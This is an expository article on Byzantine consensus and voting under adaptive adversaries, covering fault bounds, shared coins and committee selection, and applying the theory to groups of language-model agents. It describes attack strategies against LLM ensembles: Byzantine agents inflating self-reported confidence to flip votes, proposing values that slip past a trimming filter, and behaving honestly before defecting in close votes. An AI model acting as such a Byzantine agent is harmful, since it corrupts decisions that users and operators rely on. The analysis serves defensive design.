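# Robustness of multi-agent consensus and voting to adversaries that change strategy

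## Agreement, voting and faulty agents: the basic model

A multi-agent system is a set of programs or machines that work on a shared task by exchanging messages. The agents often have to turn many proposals into one decision. For example, the servers behind a database must agree on the order of transactions, and a group of language models may have to choose one answer to a question. The usual methods are voting and consensus protocols, in which agents exchange proposals until they agree on one. Both methods have to work when some agents are broken or hostile, and a hostile agent may change its behavior over time.

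The standard term for such an agent is Byzantine. It comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city try to agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including lying and changing its behaviour from round to round. An honest agent follows the prescribed procedure, though it may still give a wrong answer. The number of agents is n, and the fault bound, f, is the largest number of Byzantine agents a method is designed to withstand. For decades designers mostly had software bugs and hardware glitches in mind; Efron (2026), in *Beyond Worst Case Consensus In The Era Of Blockchains*, dates the turn towards deliberate attackers to the arrival of Bitcoin in 2008.

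The definition of a Byzantine agent puts no limit on its behaviour, so a proof that a protocol withstands f Byzantine agents already covers agents that switch strategy halfway through. The proof does not apply when more than f agents are Byzantine, and it does not guarantee that the decision is correct.

### Agreeing and being right

People use "consensus" for two tasks: getting all honest agents to reach the same decision, and getting the group to reach the right answer, usually by a vote. In the literature on language models, Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found it sometimes unclear whether two papers meant the same thing by "consensus" and "majority voting".

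In the agreement task, each agent starts with an input value, and *What is Consensus?* (Nayak and Abraham, 2019) gives three conditions for a protocol to meet. Agreement requires that no two honest agents decide on different values. Validity requires that if all honest agents start with the same value, they decide on that value. Termination requires that every honest agent eventually decides. Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. A safety violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone, whereas a liveness violation means that some honest agent never decides. Many designers therefore let a protocol stall for a while if this ensures that honest agents never decide on different values.

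Validity guarantees neither a majority outcome nor a correct one. If four honest agents start with "yes" and three with "no", either outcome satisfies validity. If all of them start with the same wrong value, validity requires them to adopt it. Definitions also vary. *Consensus and Replicated State Machines*, a set of lecture notes by Krzyzanowski (2026), requires only that some process proposed the chosen value, so a Byzantine agent's own proposal would qualify.

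The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* recounts Condorcet's classic 1785 proof that a majority vote on a yes/no question becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty. The proof assumes that voters err independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. It also assumes that nobody lies on purpose and that the votes reach the count intact, and both of these assumptions matter below.

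### Rounds, networks and equivocation

Designers usually describe a protocol in rounds. In each round, an agent sends messages, receives the other agents' messages and updates its state. How long it should wait for a message depends on the network. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) distinguishes three network models. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time. In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually, but the delay has no limit, so an agent cannot tell a silent peer from a slow one. A partially synchronous network behaves asynchronously until an unknown moment and synchronously after it.

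A designer who assumes that message delay never exceeds ten minutes may build a protocol with very long timeouts, while assuming a limit of a tenth of a second may lead to a protocol that violates its safety guarantee when messages take longer. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that on an asynchronous network, where no limit on delay is assumed, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may crash. Randomized protocols avoid this problem by reaching a decision with probability one, but without a fixed deadline.

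Byzantine agents are worse than crashed ones mainly because they can equivocate, which means sending different messages to different recipients in the same round. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) illustrates this with processors that synchronize their clocks by averaging the readings they exchange. If one faulty processor reports different times to different processors, the honest ones compute different averages even though each calculates correctly.

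### Why three agents are not enough

Without signatures, three processors cannot tolerate one faulty processor among them. Engineers once generally assumed they could, according to Lamport's later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues. To see why they cannot, suppose agent A sends "yes" or "no" to agents B and C. If B and C are both honest, they must end with the same value. If A is honest, any honest recipient must end with the value A sent.

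Suppose A is honest and sends "yes" to both B and C, while C is Byzantine and tells B that A said "no". B now has conflicting messages from A and C. Since A is honest, B has to decide "yes".

Now let A be the Byzantine agent. It sends "yes" to B and "no" to C, and C truthfully reports the "no" to B. B has the same messages as before, so it again decides "yes". C has a "no" from A and a report of "yes" from B, so by the same reasoning it must decide "no", and the two honest agents disagree.

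Asking further questions does not help, because the Byzantine agent can keep both stories consistent. Lamport and colleagues gave this argument but warned readers to distrust such informal reasoning, and referred them to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof. Pease and colleagues allow infinitely many rounds in that proof and still find agreement impossible. In a post on the 1985 proof by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes how the Byzantine agent can keep up the deception by running simulated copies of the other agents. The post adds that the bound also rules out randomized protocols with a small constant chance of error.

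The impossibility result for three agents generalizes to f Byzantine agents. If a protocol let 3f agents reach agreement when f of them were Byzantine, three agents could run it by each simulating f participants. A single Byzantine agent among the three would control only f simulated participants, so the protocol would still work and the three would reach agreement, which the three-agent result rules out. Agreement without signatures therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1.

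That number is also sufficient. With four agents and one fault, A sends its value to B, C and D, each of them relays what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three reports. If A is honest and D lies, B receives two true reports and one false one, so it still gets the right value, as does C. If A is the liar and sends three different values, B, C and D relay them faithfully and end up with the same three reports. With no majority, they all choose the same default. For larger f, the procedure is recursive and takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows steeply.

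A counting argument in the proof by Pease and colleagues explains the factor of three in n > 3f. Suppose an honest agent accepts a value only if more than (n + f)/2 agents back it. Any two groups of that size share more than f members, so they share at least one honest agent. Since an honest agent backs only one value, no two honest agents can accept different values. The Byzantine agents may refuse to back anything, so the n − f honest agents must be numerous enough to form such a group alone. This requires n − f > (n + f)/2, which is equivalent to n > 3f.

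### What signatures and a trusted counter change

In the three-agent case, B could not check C's report. Digital signatures solve this because anyone can verify a signature but only its owner can produce it. C can no longer invent a "no" from A. If A signs both a "yes" and a "no", B and C show each other the two signed messages, see that A is Byzantine and apply the same default. Lamport and colleagues extended this to any number of Byzantine agents. Each agent adds its signature to a value before relaying it. A value that arrives in the last round carries enough signatures that at least one comes from an honest agent, which has already sent the value to everyone.

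This result applies to broadcast, where a single sender has a value to pass on. When every agent starts with its own input, signatures lower the requirement only to n ≥ 2f + 1. For example, suppose one of two agents starts with "yes" and the other with "no". Each must allow for the possibility that the other is Byzantine, in which case validity requires it to decide on its own value. If both are honest, they therefore disagree. Signatures don't prevent this, because they identify the author of an input but cannot certify that the author is honest. Sources give different figures for signed messages because some cover broadcast and others cover this second task. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) adds that an honest majority is also necessary when outsiders must be able to verify the decision afterwards.

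Signatures lose this advantage on a partially synchronous network. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, proved that agreement there requires n ≥ 3f + 1 with or without signatures. An agent cannot wait for more than n − f replies, since f peers may never answer, and it may decide before it receives evidence that someone signed two conflicting messages.

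In a vote with a trusted counter, every agent sends one ballot to the counter, which publishes one result. Faulty agents cannot equivocate, because each ballot has only one recipient, and all honest agents read the same result. That result is correct only if the correct votes outnumber all the others. If every honest agent votes correctly, n ≥ 2f + 1 is enough.

| Task | Without signatures | With signatures |
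|---|---|---|
| Broadcast from one sender, synchronous network | n ≥ 3f + 1 | any number of Byzantine agents |
| Agreement on the agents' own inputs, synchronous network | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 2f + 1 |
| Agreement, partially synchronous network | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 |
| Majority vote, trusted counter, all honest agents right | n ≥ 2f + 1 | n ≥ 2f + 1 |

The lower figure for voting holds only under certain conditions. The counter must be reliable, because it is a single point of failure. The honest agents must also receive the same question. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty source can send different inputs to different processors, which then return different outputs even though they are working correctly. The honest agents must also answer correctly, and they are often wrong.

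### Groups of language models

Most groups of language-model agents use some form of multi-agent debate. In the standard form, described in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), each agent first answers the question independently. In each later round, it sees the previous answers of some or all of its peers and revises its own. After the last round, a majority vote usually decides the group's answer. Some systems use a judge instead, or continue until no agent objects, but Tillmann reports that nearly all of them stop after a fixed number of rounds anyway.

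If one ordinary program collects and counts the final answers, it is a trusted counter, and the system needs a majority of correct votes. The 3f + 1 bound applies again when agents message each other directly and each draws its own conclusion. Even then, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) stresses that the bound guarantees only that a correct algorithm exists, not that language models prompted to agree will carry one out. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that such models often fail to agree even with no adversary present.

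It is doubtful that the debate itself contributes much. Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven benchmarks. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best debate format 73.8%, and a plain vote on the initial answers 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. They explain this with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for each possible answer and adds one for every peer it hears give that answer. If all agents start out alike, debate changes individual agents' beliefs but not the expected belief in the correct answer. Under the same model, a Byzantine peer that repeats a wrong answer adds to that answer's tally in every round, so the expected belief in the correct answer falls. In a plain vote, that peer casts one ballot and cannot influence the others.

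### Ten voters, three of them Byzantine

Suppose ten agents answer a yes/no question independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, and a trusted counter requires a strict majority of at least six votes. The number of correct votes follows a binomial distribution, so the group answers correctly about 85% of the time and ties another 10% of the time. The group is clearly more accurate than any one member, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest.

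Now let three of the ten be Byzantine and always vote for the wrong answer. Six correct votes must come from the remaining seven agents, so at most one of those may err:

7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.33

The chance of a correct majority has fallen from 85% to about 33%, less than half the accuracy of a single honest agent. The vote ties 32% of the time, and the wrong answer wins the remaining 35%. To get back to 85%, each honest agent would have to be right 90% of the time.

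Adding more agents of the same kind does not fix this. If 30% of the group is Byzantine and honest agents are right 70% of the time, the expected share of correct votes is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Because this is below half, the chance of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group becomes very large. When honest agents are this accurate, Condorcet's effect works in the group's favour only if the Byzantine share is below two sevenths, or about 29%.

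A group of ten agents, three of them Byzantine, exactly meets the bound n ≥ 3f + 1. A sound agreement protocol would therefore ensure that all seven honest agents record the same result, but that result would be wrong two times in three.

The attackers in this example never change their behaviour and have no reason to. In a single yes/no vote, Byzantine agents that know the right answer do the most damage by always voting against it, and an occasional honest vote only helps the group. Changing behaviour helps attackers when an agent's earlier conduct affects later outcomes, for instance when the vote counter gives more weight to voters with a good record.

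## Stating what the adversary can change

People call an attacker "adaptive" if it changes what its agents do, picks new agents to corrupt during the run, reacts to messages it has just seen, or knows the voting rule and exploits its weak points. A method can withstand one of these powers and fail against another, so a claim that it "resists adaptive attackers" means little unless the author specifies which powers the attacker has.

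The differences are easier to see in a small network. Seven agents, numbered 1 to 7, must agree on "yes" or "no" over a synchronous network without signatures. The fault bound is f = 2, the most that n ≥ 3f + 1 allows. An honest agent backs only one value per decision and accepts a value when at least five agents back it. A full protocol must also specify what happens when neither value reaches five. As in most of the theory, one adversary directs all the Byzantine agents, so they can coordinate perfectly.

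### What the corrupted agents do

Suppose agents 6 and 7 are Byzantine. They follow the procedure for ten decisions, but in the eleventh they tell agents 1 and 2 that they back "yes" and tell the others that they back "no". This is strategy switching, because the same agents stay corrupted and only their behavior changes.

The switch cannot make two honest agents accept different values, because any two groups of five still share at least one honest agent. This is true regardless of what agents 6 and 7 did in the first ten decisions.

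Proofs of Byzantine agreement generally show that the honest agents agree for every set of at most f Byzantine agents and every way those agents might choose their messages. A way of choosing messages is a rule that takes everything the adversary has seen so far and produces the next messages. "Act honestly until round ten, then equivocate" is one such rule, and a program that learns from each round which lies work best is another. Lamport and colleagues allowed every such rule when they specified that traitors "may do anything they wish".

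But a proof covers only the kinds of fault its designer allowed for. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) ranks four kinds, with Byzantine faults as the most severe. A passive agent follows the procedure but leaks what it learns, a crashed agent stops for good, and an agent with omission faults drops some messages. A proof that assumes only crashes no longer applies once a faulty agent lies. Abraham also gives an example of a requirement for mixed faults, n > 3f + 2k, where f of the n agents are Byzantine and k crash. Under it, seven agents can withstand two Byzantine agents, or one Byzantine and one crashed, but not two Byzantine and one crashed.

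Agreement also does not determine which value wins. If the seven agents instead send ballots to a trusted counter and the honest ones split 4–1, the two Byzantine agents can only narrow the result to 4–3. If the honest agents split 3–2, the Byzantine agents can reverse it. Lamport and colleagues accepted this because, when loyal generals are almost evenly divided, neither plan can be called bad. That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for a question with a right answer. Over a series of votes, attackers who can predict the split may side with the majority when they cannot change the result and dissent only in close votes. They reverse no more votes than constant dissenters would, but they are harder to spot. A sleeper attack also exploits the extra weight they gain under a rule that rewards good conduct.

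### Which agents it corrupts, and when

A static adversary must choose which two agents to corrupt before the run begins, while an adaptive one can choose during the run, based on what it observes. The adaptive adversary is still limited to two agents in total. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) counts every agent corrupted by the end of the run toward the limit f, so an adversary that has corrupted agents 3 and 5 cannot exchange them for others.

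An adversary gains nothing by waiting if the protocol is deterministic. Suppose it waits until round 4 to corrupt agent 3. A static adversary could have corrupted agent 3 at the outset and made it act honestly until round 4, and the other agents would have received the same messages. A proof that covers every pair of Byzantine agents and every behaviour therefore covers this run. Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025) give the same result from the adversary's side in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, noting that the adversary has no reason to wait because nothing random happens during the run.

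Randomized protocols are different because many of their guarantees are probabilistic. If the seven agents drew three of their number at random to decide for everyone, a static adversary would have a one in seven chance of holding two of the three seats. An adaptive adversary could wait for the draw and then corrupt two of the members. Guarantees that hold on every possible run, such as the one provided by the count of five backers, do carry over from static to adaptive adversaries.

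The speed of corruption also matters, and Abraham distinguishes five grades of it. In the table, agent 3 sends "yes" to everyone in round 4, and the adversary decides to interfere in that same round.

| Adversary | When corruption takes effect | Agent 3's "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Only before the run | Arrives, unless agent 3 was a victim from the start |
| Delayed adaptive | A set time after the adversary chooses | Arrives |
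| Weakly adaptive | Once the agent has finished sending | Arrives, with no conflicting message that round |
| Adaptive | At once | Arrives, but agent 3 can now send a "no" as well |
| Strongly adaptive | At once, with deletion of messages in transit | May never arrive |

Abraham and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls the routers through which the agents' messages leave, and so can delete a message after its sender has sent it. The seven-agent count still works against this attacker, because two corruptions leave five honest agents whose messages get through, and five backers are enough. Protocols that reduce traffic by letting only a few agents speak are more vulnerable.

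A mobile adversary can also release agents. At most two of the seven are Byzantine at any moment, but within four steps the adversary can have controlled every agent at least once. A proof in which f counts every corruption during the run does not cover this case. After an agent is released, its memory may still be damaged, or the adversary may still have its signing key.

### What it sees before it acts

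An oblivious adversary, at the weak end of Abraham's scale, sees only the sender, recipient and length of messages to and from corrupted agents. An adversary facing private channels can read everything that corrupted agents receive but not what honest agents send each other. A full-information adversary sees every message and every agent's internal state, and often its only limit is that it cannot predict future coin tosses. A rushing adversary sees messages from the current round before it sends its own.

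The count of five backers doesn't depend on secrets, so even a full-information, rushing adversary cannot make two honest agents accept different values. Such an adversary can do more damage when agents make random choices. Dufoulon and Pandurangan use a shared coin in which each agent picks +1 or −1 at random and sends it to all the others. Each agent adds up the numbers, including its own, and reads the coin as 1 if the sum is zero or more and as 0 otherwise. The coin helps undecided agents converge only if they all read the same result.

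If the adversary corrupts two of the seven agents before the toss, the five honest numbers add up to 1 or −1 in 20 of 32 equally likely cases. In those cases, the Byzantine agents can send +1 to some agents and −1 to others, so that honest agents read different results. In the other 12 cases, or 37.5%, the honest agents are sure of a common coin because their total is at least 3 in either direction, and two numbers cannot change the reading.

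The adversary may instead see all seven numbers before it chooses which two agents to corrupt. If five agents drew +1 and two drew −1, it corrupts two of those that drew +1. The honest total falls from 3 to 1, and the same trick works. The trick fails only when the draws split 6–1 or 7–0 in either direction, which happens in 16 cases out of 128, or 12.5%. Seeing the numbers helps here only because the adversary hasn't yet chosen which agents to corrupt. If its two agents were already fixed, it could split the honest agents just as often by sending mixed numbers without seeing the draws.

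The adversary can do this only once, since it has then used both its corruptions and later tosses go back to 37.5%. Dufoulon and Pandurangan also note that a small change to their protocol makes agreement certain and leaves only the number of rounds to chance, so a spoiled coin would then delay agreement but not prevent it.

Papers can use the word "adaptive" for either kind of adversary. In *On the Round Complexity of Randomized Byzantine Agreement* (2019), an adaptive adversary chooses which parties to corrupt in the next round before it sees that round's messages, which corresponds to the 37.5% coin. In *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (Efron, 2026), the adversary can inspect the current round's coins and prepared messages and then corrupt senders before delivery, which corresponds to the 12.5% coin.

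An adversary may also see everything, but only after a delay. *Breaking the Ω̃(√n) Barrier* (Robinson, Scheideler and Setzer, 2018) studies an adversary whose view is one round old and which can block all messages to and from a fixed share of the agents in each round. Against it, nearly all agents can agree within a number of rounds proportional to log n, whereas an adversary with the same blocking power and an up-to-date view can force a number proportional to n. A protocol can easily lose the benefit of the delay. If an agent asks two random peers for their values and gets the replies a round later, the adversary has time to work out what the replies will be. In the paper's protocol, agents therefore send their values to random peers without being asked.

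### What it knows of the defence

Theorists normally assume the adversary knows the protocol. In *Byzantine-Resilient Population Protocols* (2021), for example, the adversary knows the algorithm from the start and can predict everything except the random choices. The guarantee in the seven-agent network also holds even if the adversary knows the whole rule.

Experimenters often give the adversary less power. Anand and Pappas gave their language-model agents a trimming filter, and the agents reached agreement in nearly every trial, even with more Byzantine agents than the classical bound allows. But Anand and Pappas had not told the attackers about the filter, and had instructed them to push towards the extremes of the range, where the filter removes values. They point out that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range. The success beyond the bound is therefore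 evidence only about attackers that don't know about the filter.

An adversary that knows the voting rule can change the outcome without corrupting more agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes an existing method that selects answers by the agents' self-reported confidence, because it implicitly assumes that Byzantine agents report theirs honestly. Suppose the seven-agent network chooses the answer with the highest total reported confidence. Four honest agents are right and one is wrong, each with 60% confidence. If the two Byzantine agents back the wrong answer and also report 60%, the right answer wins by 2.4 to 1.8. If they know the rule and report 100%, the wrong answer wins by 2.6 to 2.4. In both cases, a plain count would have given the right answer by four votes to three.

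### "Strongly adaptive" has several meanings

Abraham and colleagues call an adversary strongly adaptive if it can delete messages already sent. Robinson and colleagues use the term for an adversary that observes the current state of the system, including the latest coin flips. Efron's strongly adaptive adversary sees the coin flips and prepared messages, and can replace the messages of any sender it corrupts before they arrive.

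In *On the Complexity of Asynchronous Agreement Against Powerful Adversaries*, Lewko and Lewko (2013) consider an adversary that wipes the memories of up to a fixed number of agents in each window of time. Those agents then carry on honestly. With a limit of two, this adversary could reset every agent in a group of seven within four windows, which an adversary limited to two corruptions per run cannot do. But the agents it resets never lie about their random choices. Lewko and Lewko call it incomparable to the usual Byzantine adversary, so a proof against one does not carry over to the other.

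The meaning of "weakly adaptive" also varies between papers. *On the complexity of fault-tolerant consensus* (2019) uses it for an adversary that must fix the set of crash-prone agents in advance but can choose when each one crashes, while Abraham uses it for one that chooses its victims during the run but takes control of them after a short delay. A reader comparing two protocols therefore has to check how each paper defines the term.

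### Does the theory fail for language models?

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, concludes that the guarantees of classical fault tolerance do not apply to networks of language-model agents. Chu argues that these guarantees assume deterministic, verifiable agents, while language models are random and opaque and may turn Byzantine gradually. Chu adds that they also assume a fixed, known number of Byzantine agents, while in practice a compromise can spread.

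The objection about determinism is wrong for Byzantine agents. Chu cites Lamport and colleagues for it, but they let traitors do anything. Chu also cites *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which lets faulty machines behave arbitrarily and coordinate with each other. A gradual change makes no difference either, because these protocols do not wait to detect a bad agent, and an agent that will start lying in round 50 counts towards f from the beginning.

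Chu's case about honest agents is stronger for at least one kind of system. Castro and Liskov's method copies a service onto several machines, which all carry out each request. The user accepts a result once f + 1 machines return it, or three in a network of seven. This works only if honest machines are deterministic. Seven language models answering separately may produce seven different texts, in which case no three would match. But the machines have to be deterministic only because they all repeat the same computation. If one agent writes a text and the others only agree on whether to adopt it, nobody has to reproduce it. Agreement itself doesn't require determinism, and in randomized protocols honest agents even toss coins.

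The theory assumes that honest agents follow the protocol, and language models often fail to. In one of Anand and Pappas's settings, with 15 honest agents and two Byzantine ones, the honest agents reached agreement in none of ten trials when they relied on their prompts alone, and in all ten when ordinary code filtered the proposals first. The classical bound allows five Byzantine agents in a group of 17. Anand and Pappas call the failure "not a contradiction of the theory". A model that miscounts votes counts toward f even if nobody has attacked it, which is a good reason to leave counting and relaying to ordinary programs.

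The number of Byzantine agents need not be fixed or known either. The theory requires an upper limit on that number, which an adaptive adversary may approach gradually during the run. When Anand and Pappas set their filter for six Byzantine agents while the true number was zero, two or four, the honest agents still agreed in every trial.

Chu is right to worry about compromise spreading, because it can push the number of Byzantine agents past the limit. Suppose a third agent in the seven-agent network is compromised. Two of the four remaining honest agents back "yes" and two back "no". The three Byzantine agents tell one honest agent that they back "yes" and another that they back "no". Each of those two agents then counts five backers, and they accept different values. Castro and Liskov assumed that machines fail independently. To make that assumption plausible under attack, they advised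 giving each machine different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators. Seven copies of one language model fall far short of this advice.

Chu also credits Jo and Park (2025), *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, with a proof that Byzantine robustness for random language-model agents requires new ways of verifying their output, but the paper contains no such proof. It presents a system in which some agents write answers, others score them, and a robust average of the scores determines the winner. The system relies on the usual assumptions that honest agents follow the protocol and form a majority of each group.

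Its experiment fits the classical pattern. With eight honest scorers and one sample question, the system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine scorers. It chose the attackers' answer with seven, the first number above the paper's stated limit. The attackers followed a script, giving full marks to the Byzantine answer and zero to the rest, so the experiment does not show how the system would perform against subtler scoring.

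### What a threat statement has to answer

Anyone who chooses or judges a method can turn these distinctions into questions:

1. Which faults count towards f, and do they include honest models that fail to follow the procedure?
2. Does f limit the total over the whole run or the number at any one moment, and what reason is there to believe it?
3. When does the adversary choose its victims, how fast does it gain control, and can it delete their messages or release them later?
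4. Does it see message contents, internal states and the current round's coins before it acts?
5. Does it know the rule for combining answers, and can it forge signatures or delay honest messages?
6. Which guarantee has to hold: that honest agents never disagree, that they eventually decide, or that the decision is correct?

For the seven-agent network, the statement might be as follows. At most two agents depart from the procedure during the whole run, for any reason. The adversary may choose them at any time, after seeing every message and coin flip of the current round, and may delete the messages they have just sent. It knows the protocol but cannot release agents it has chosen or delay honest agents' messages. Honest agents must never accept different values, and must decide with probability one. If all seven agents run the same model, the limit of two is the hardest part of this statement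 to defend.

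## Choosing a protocol when the adversary picks its victims during the run

An adaptive adversary has no advantage over a static one against a deterministic protocol, but deterministic protocols are slow. Fischer and Lynch proved in 1982 that they need at least f + 1 rounds in the worst case to tolerate f faulty agents. The minimum is three rounds for seven agents with f = 2, and 3,001 for 10,000 agents with f = 3,000. Designers of large systems therefore let agents make random choices, which an adaptive adversary can exploit.

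### Agreement with a shared coin

The usual randomized design goes back to Rabin in 1983, and Dufoulon and Pandurangan use a version of it for synchronous networks. Suppose ten agents, up to three of them Byzantine, must choose "yes" or "no". In the first round of each two-round phase, every agent sends its current value to all the others, and an agent that counts at least seven copies of one value marks it. Since any two groups of seven share an honest agent, no two honest agents can mark different values.

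In the second round, every agent sends its value again and reports whether it has marked it. What an agent does next depends on how many marked copies of a value it counts:

- With seven or more, it adopts the value and finishes.
- With four to six, it adopts the value and continues.
- With fewer than four, it takes its value from a coin toss that all agents share.

Three Byzantine agents cannot produce four marked copies, so an agent adopts only a value that some honest agent has marked. If one agent counts seven marked copies, at least four come from honest agents. All the other agents receive these four as well, so they adopt the same value and finish soon afterwards.

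If nobody finishes in a phase, some honest agents may hold the marked value while the rest follow the coin. The adversary can influence which value honest agents mark, but only before the toss, so a fair coin matches the marked value half the time. When it does, all honest agents start the next phase in agreement. The expected number of phases is a small constant, however large the group.

Agents without a shared coin can each toss their own, as Ben-Or and Bracha proposed in the 1980s, and repeat until enough of the tosses agree. In Bracha's protocol, the chance of this is at least 1 in 2ⁿ⁻ᶠ⁻¹ per attempt (Huang, Pettie and Zhu, 2022, *Byzantine Agreement in Polynomial Time with Near-Optimal Resilience*). For seven agents with f = 2, this lower bound is 1 in 16, which many applications could tolerate. For 100 agents with f = 33, it is 1 in 2⁶⁶.

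### How an adaptive adversary spoils the coin

Dufoulon and Pandurangan make the shared coin by adding up the agents' own tosses of +1 or −1, as in the earlier seven-agent example. With 10,000 agents, the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so it is typically about 100 away from zero. An adversary that sees the tosses before choosing its victims can corrupt 50 agents that tossed +1 and have them send −1 instead. Each switch lowers the total by two, so 50 switches cancel a total of +100. If the total is slightly smaller, the corrupted agents can send +1 to some honest agents and −1 to others, so that the honest agents get different coin results.

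The coin survives 50 such corruptions in about 32% of tosses, 100 in about 5%, and 150 in about 0.3%. Those 150 agents are only 1.5% of the group, far below the one-third that agreement can withstand. If the adversary had to choose its 150 victims before the toss, the coin would survive about 13% of the time.

No rule for combining the tosses removes this weakness. Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved that an adaptive adversary with full information can almost always fix the result of any such coin by corrupting on the order of √n agents, up to logarithmic factors.

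### How many rounds the adversary can force

Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or showed in 1998 that this weakness slows every randomized protocol. Their adversary can only crash agents. In each round, it sees the new random choices and crashes up to about √(n log n) agents, which is enough to keep the outcome undecided with high probability. With f crashes in total, it can do this for about f/√(n log n) rounds, so the expected number of rounds is at least of that order. By contrast, Goldwasser, Pavlov and Vaikuntanathan gave a protocol in 2006 that takes O(log n) rounds against a static adversary when f is a fixed margin below n/3.

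The 1998 bound cannot be improved for crashes, but a Byzantine agent can do more damage because it can lie again in every later round. Efron used this in July 2026 to raise the bound to order f²/(n log n), the square of the old one. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix all the coin tosses in advance, and the protocol becomes deterministic. An adversary can then keep it undecided for R rounds by crashing at most one agent per round.
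2. The number of such crash plans is at most about n raised to a multiple of R. At least one plan must therefore work for a share p of all possible coin tosses, where log(1/p) is at most of order R log n.
3. An adaptive adversary can steer a run into any event of probability p by corrupting about √(n log(1/p)) agents. Here that comes to √(nR log n), so a budget of f lasts for R ≈ f²/(n log n) rounds.

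Efron got the first draft of the third step from an OpenAI model, which worked on it for about two hours.

Chor and Coan's 1985 protocol takes on the order of f/log n rounds. It remained the best for four decades, until Dufoulon and Pandurangan reduced the order to the smaller of f² log n/n and f/log n. Their protocol divides the agents into fixed committees and has a different one toss the coin in each phase, while all agents continue to exchange and count values. A committee of s agents still produces a usable coin with constant probability if at most ½√s of its members are corrupt, so the adversary has to corrupt a separate group of agents for each coin it wants to spoil.

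Suppose 10,000 agents form 100 committees of 100, and the adversary can corrupt 250 agents. It can place five or more corrupted agents in at most 50 committees. Each of the other 50 committees tosses a coin that comes out the same for everyone, and equal to the marked value, at least 18% of the time. The chance that all 50 coins fail to do this is about 1 in 25,000. It does not matter that the adversary knows the committees in advance, because the committees only toss coins and do not decide anything.

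The table leaves out constant factors and uses natural logarithms, so its figures show how the bounds grow and do not predict running times.

| Result | Order of rounds | n = 10,000, f = 3,000 | n = 1,000,000, f = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic protocols | f + 1 | 3,001 | 1,001 |
| Chor and Coan, adaptive adversary | f/log n | 326 | 72 |
| Dufoulon and Pandurangan, adaptive adversary | smaller of f² log n/n and f/log n | 326 | 14 |
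| Efron's lower bound, adaptive adversary | f²/(n log n) | 98 | below 1 |
| Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or's lower bound, adaptive adversary | f/√(n log n) | 10 | below 1 |
| Best protocol, static adversary | log n | 9 | 14 |

The newer protocol improves on Chor and Coan's only when f is below about n/log² n, which is a few thousand for a million agents. In that range, it removes most of the penalty for facing an adaptive adversary.

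### A coin the adversary cannot read

The lower bounds assume an adversary that sees every agent's memory. If honest agents can keep secrets and the adversary cannot break cryptography, an expected constant number of rounds is enough. *Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience* (Abraham, Malkhi and Spiegelman, 2018) achieves this even on an asynchronous network, with f < n/3 and an adaptive adversary.

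Before the run, a trusted dealer gives every agent a secret key for producing its share of each toss. Any f + 1 valid shares determine the result, so the Byzantine agents cannot compute it until an honest agent releases a share. They cannot change the result either, because anyone can detect a false share.

The protocol uses this coin to choose a leader after the fact. All n agents act as leaders at the same time, each trying to get its own proposal through. The agents reveal the coin only after enough of them have finished, and it determines whose attempt counts. An adversary that then corrupts the chosen leader cannot stop a proposal that has already gone through. If the coin picks a leader that had not finished, the agents try again. The method takes on the order of n² messages, and all the agents have to trust the dealer, who could predict every toss.

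### Letting a small committee decide

If 1,000 agents all message each other, they send about a million messages per round. A randomly drawn committee of 20 can run the agreement protocol and announce the result with far fewer messages.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents are already corrupt when the committee is drawn. A committee of 20 without signatures tolerates six Byzantine members, and the chance of drawing seven or more is about 0.2%. With signatures on a synchronous network, it tolerates nine, and the chance of drawing ten or more is about 5 in a million. A system that draws a new committee for each of 1,000 decisions should not accept a 0.2% risk per draw, because it would probably draw at least one committee with too many corrupt members. The risk falls quickly as committees grow. With 100 members and no signatures, it is below one in ten billion.

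These figures mean little if the adversary can wait for a public draw before choosing whom to corrupt, as in the earlier example with three seats. If it can corrupt 100 participants, it can take all 20 seats, or every seat on a committee of 100. Abraham, Chan and colleagues give this as the reason simple committee election fails against adaptive adversaries.

### Secret self-selection

The usual remedy is to keep the committee's membership secret until its members send their messages. In *Algorand*, Chen and Micali (2016) designed this method for a payment system whose users must agree on each new block of transactions. The method relies on a verifiable random function, whose output only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key.

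For each step of the protocol, a user signs a public random value, the seed, and turns the signature into a number. If the number is below a threshold, the user is on the committee for that step, and the signature proves it. Nobody else can compute the number before the user reveals the signature. The signature scheme allows only one valid signature per message, so a user can't keep signing until the number is low enough.

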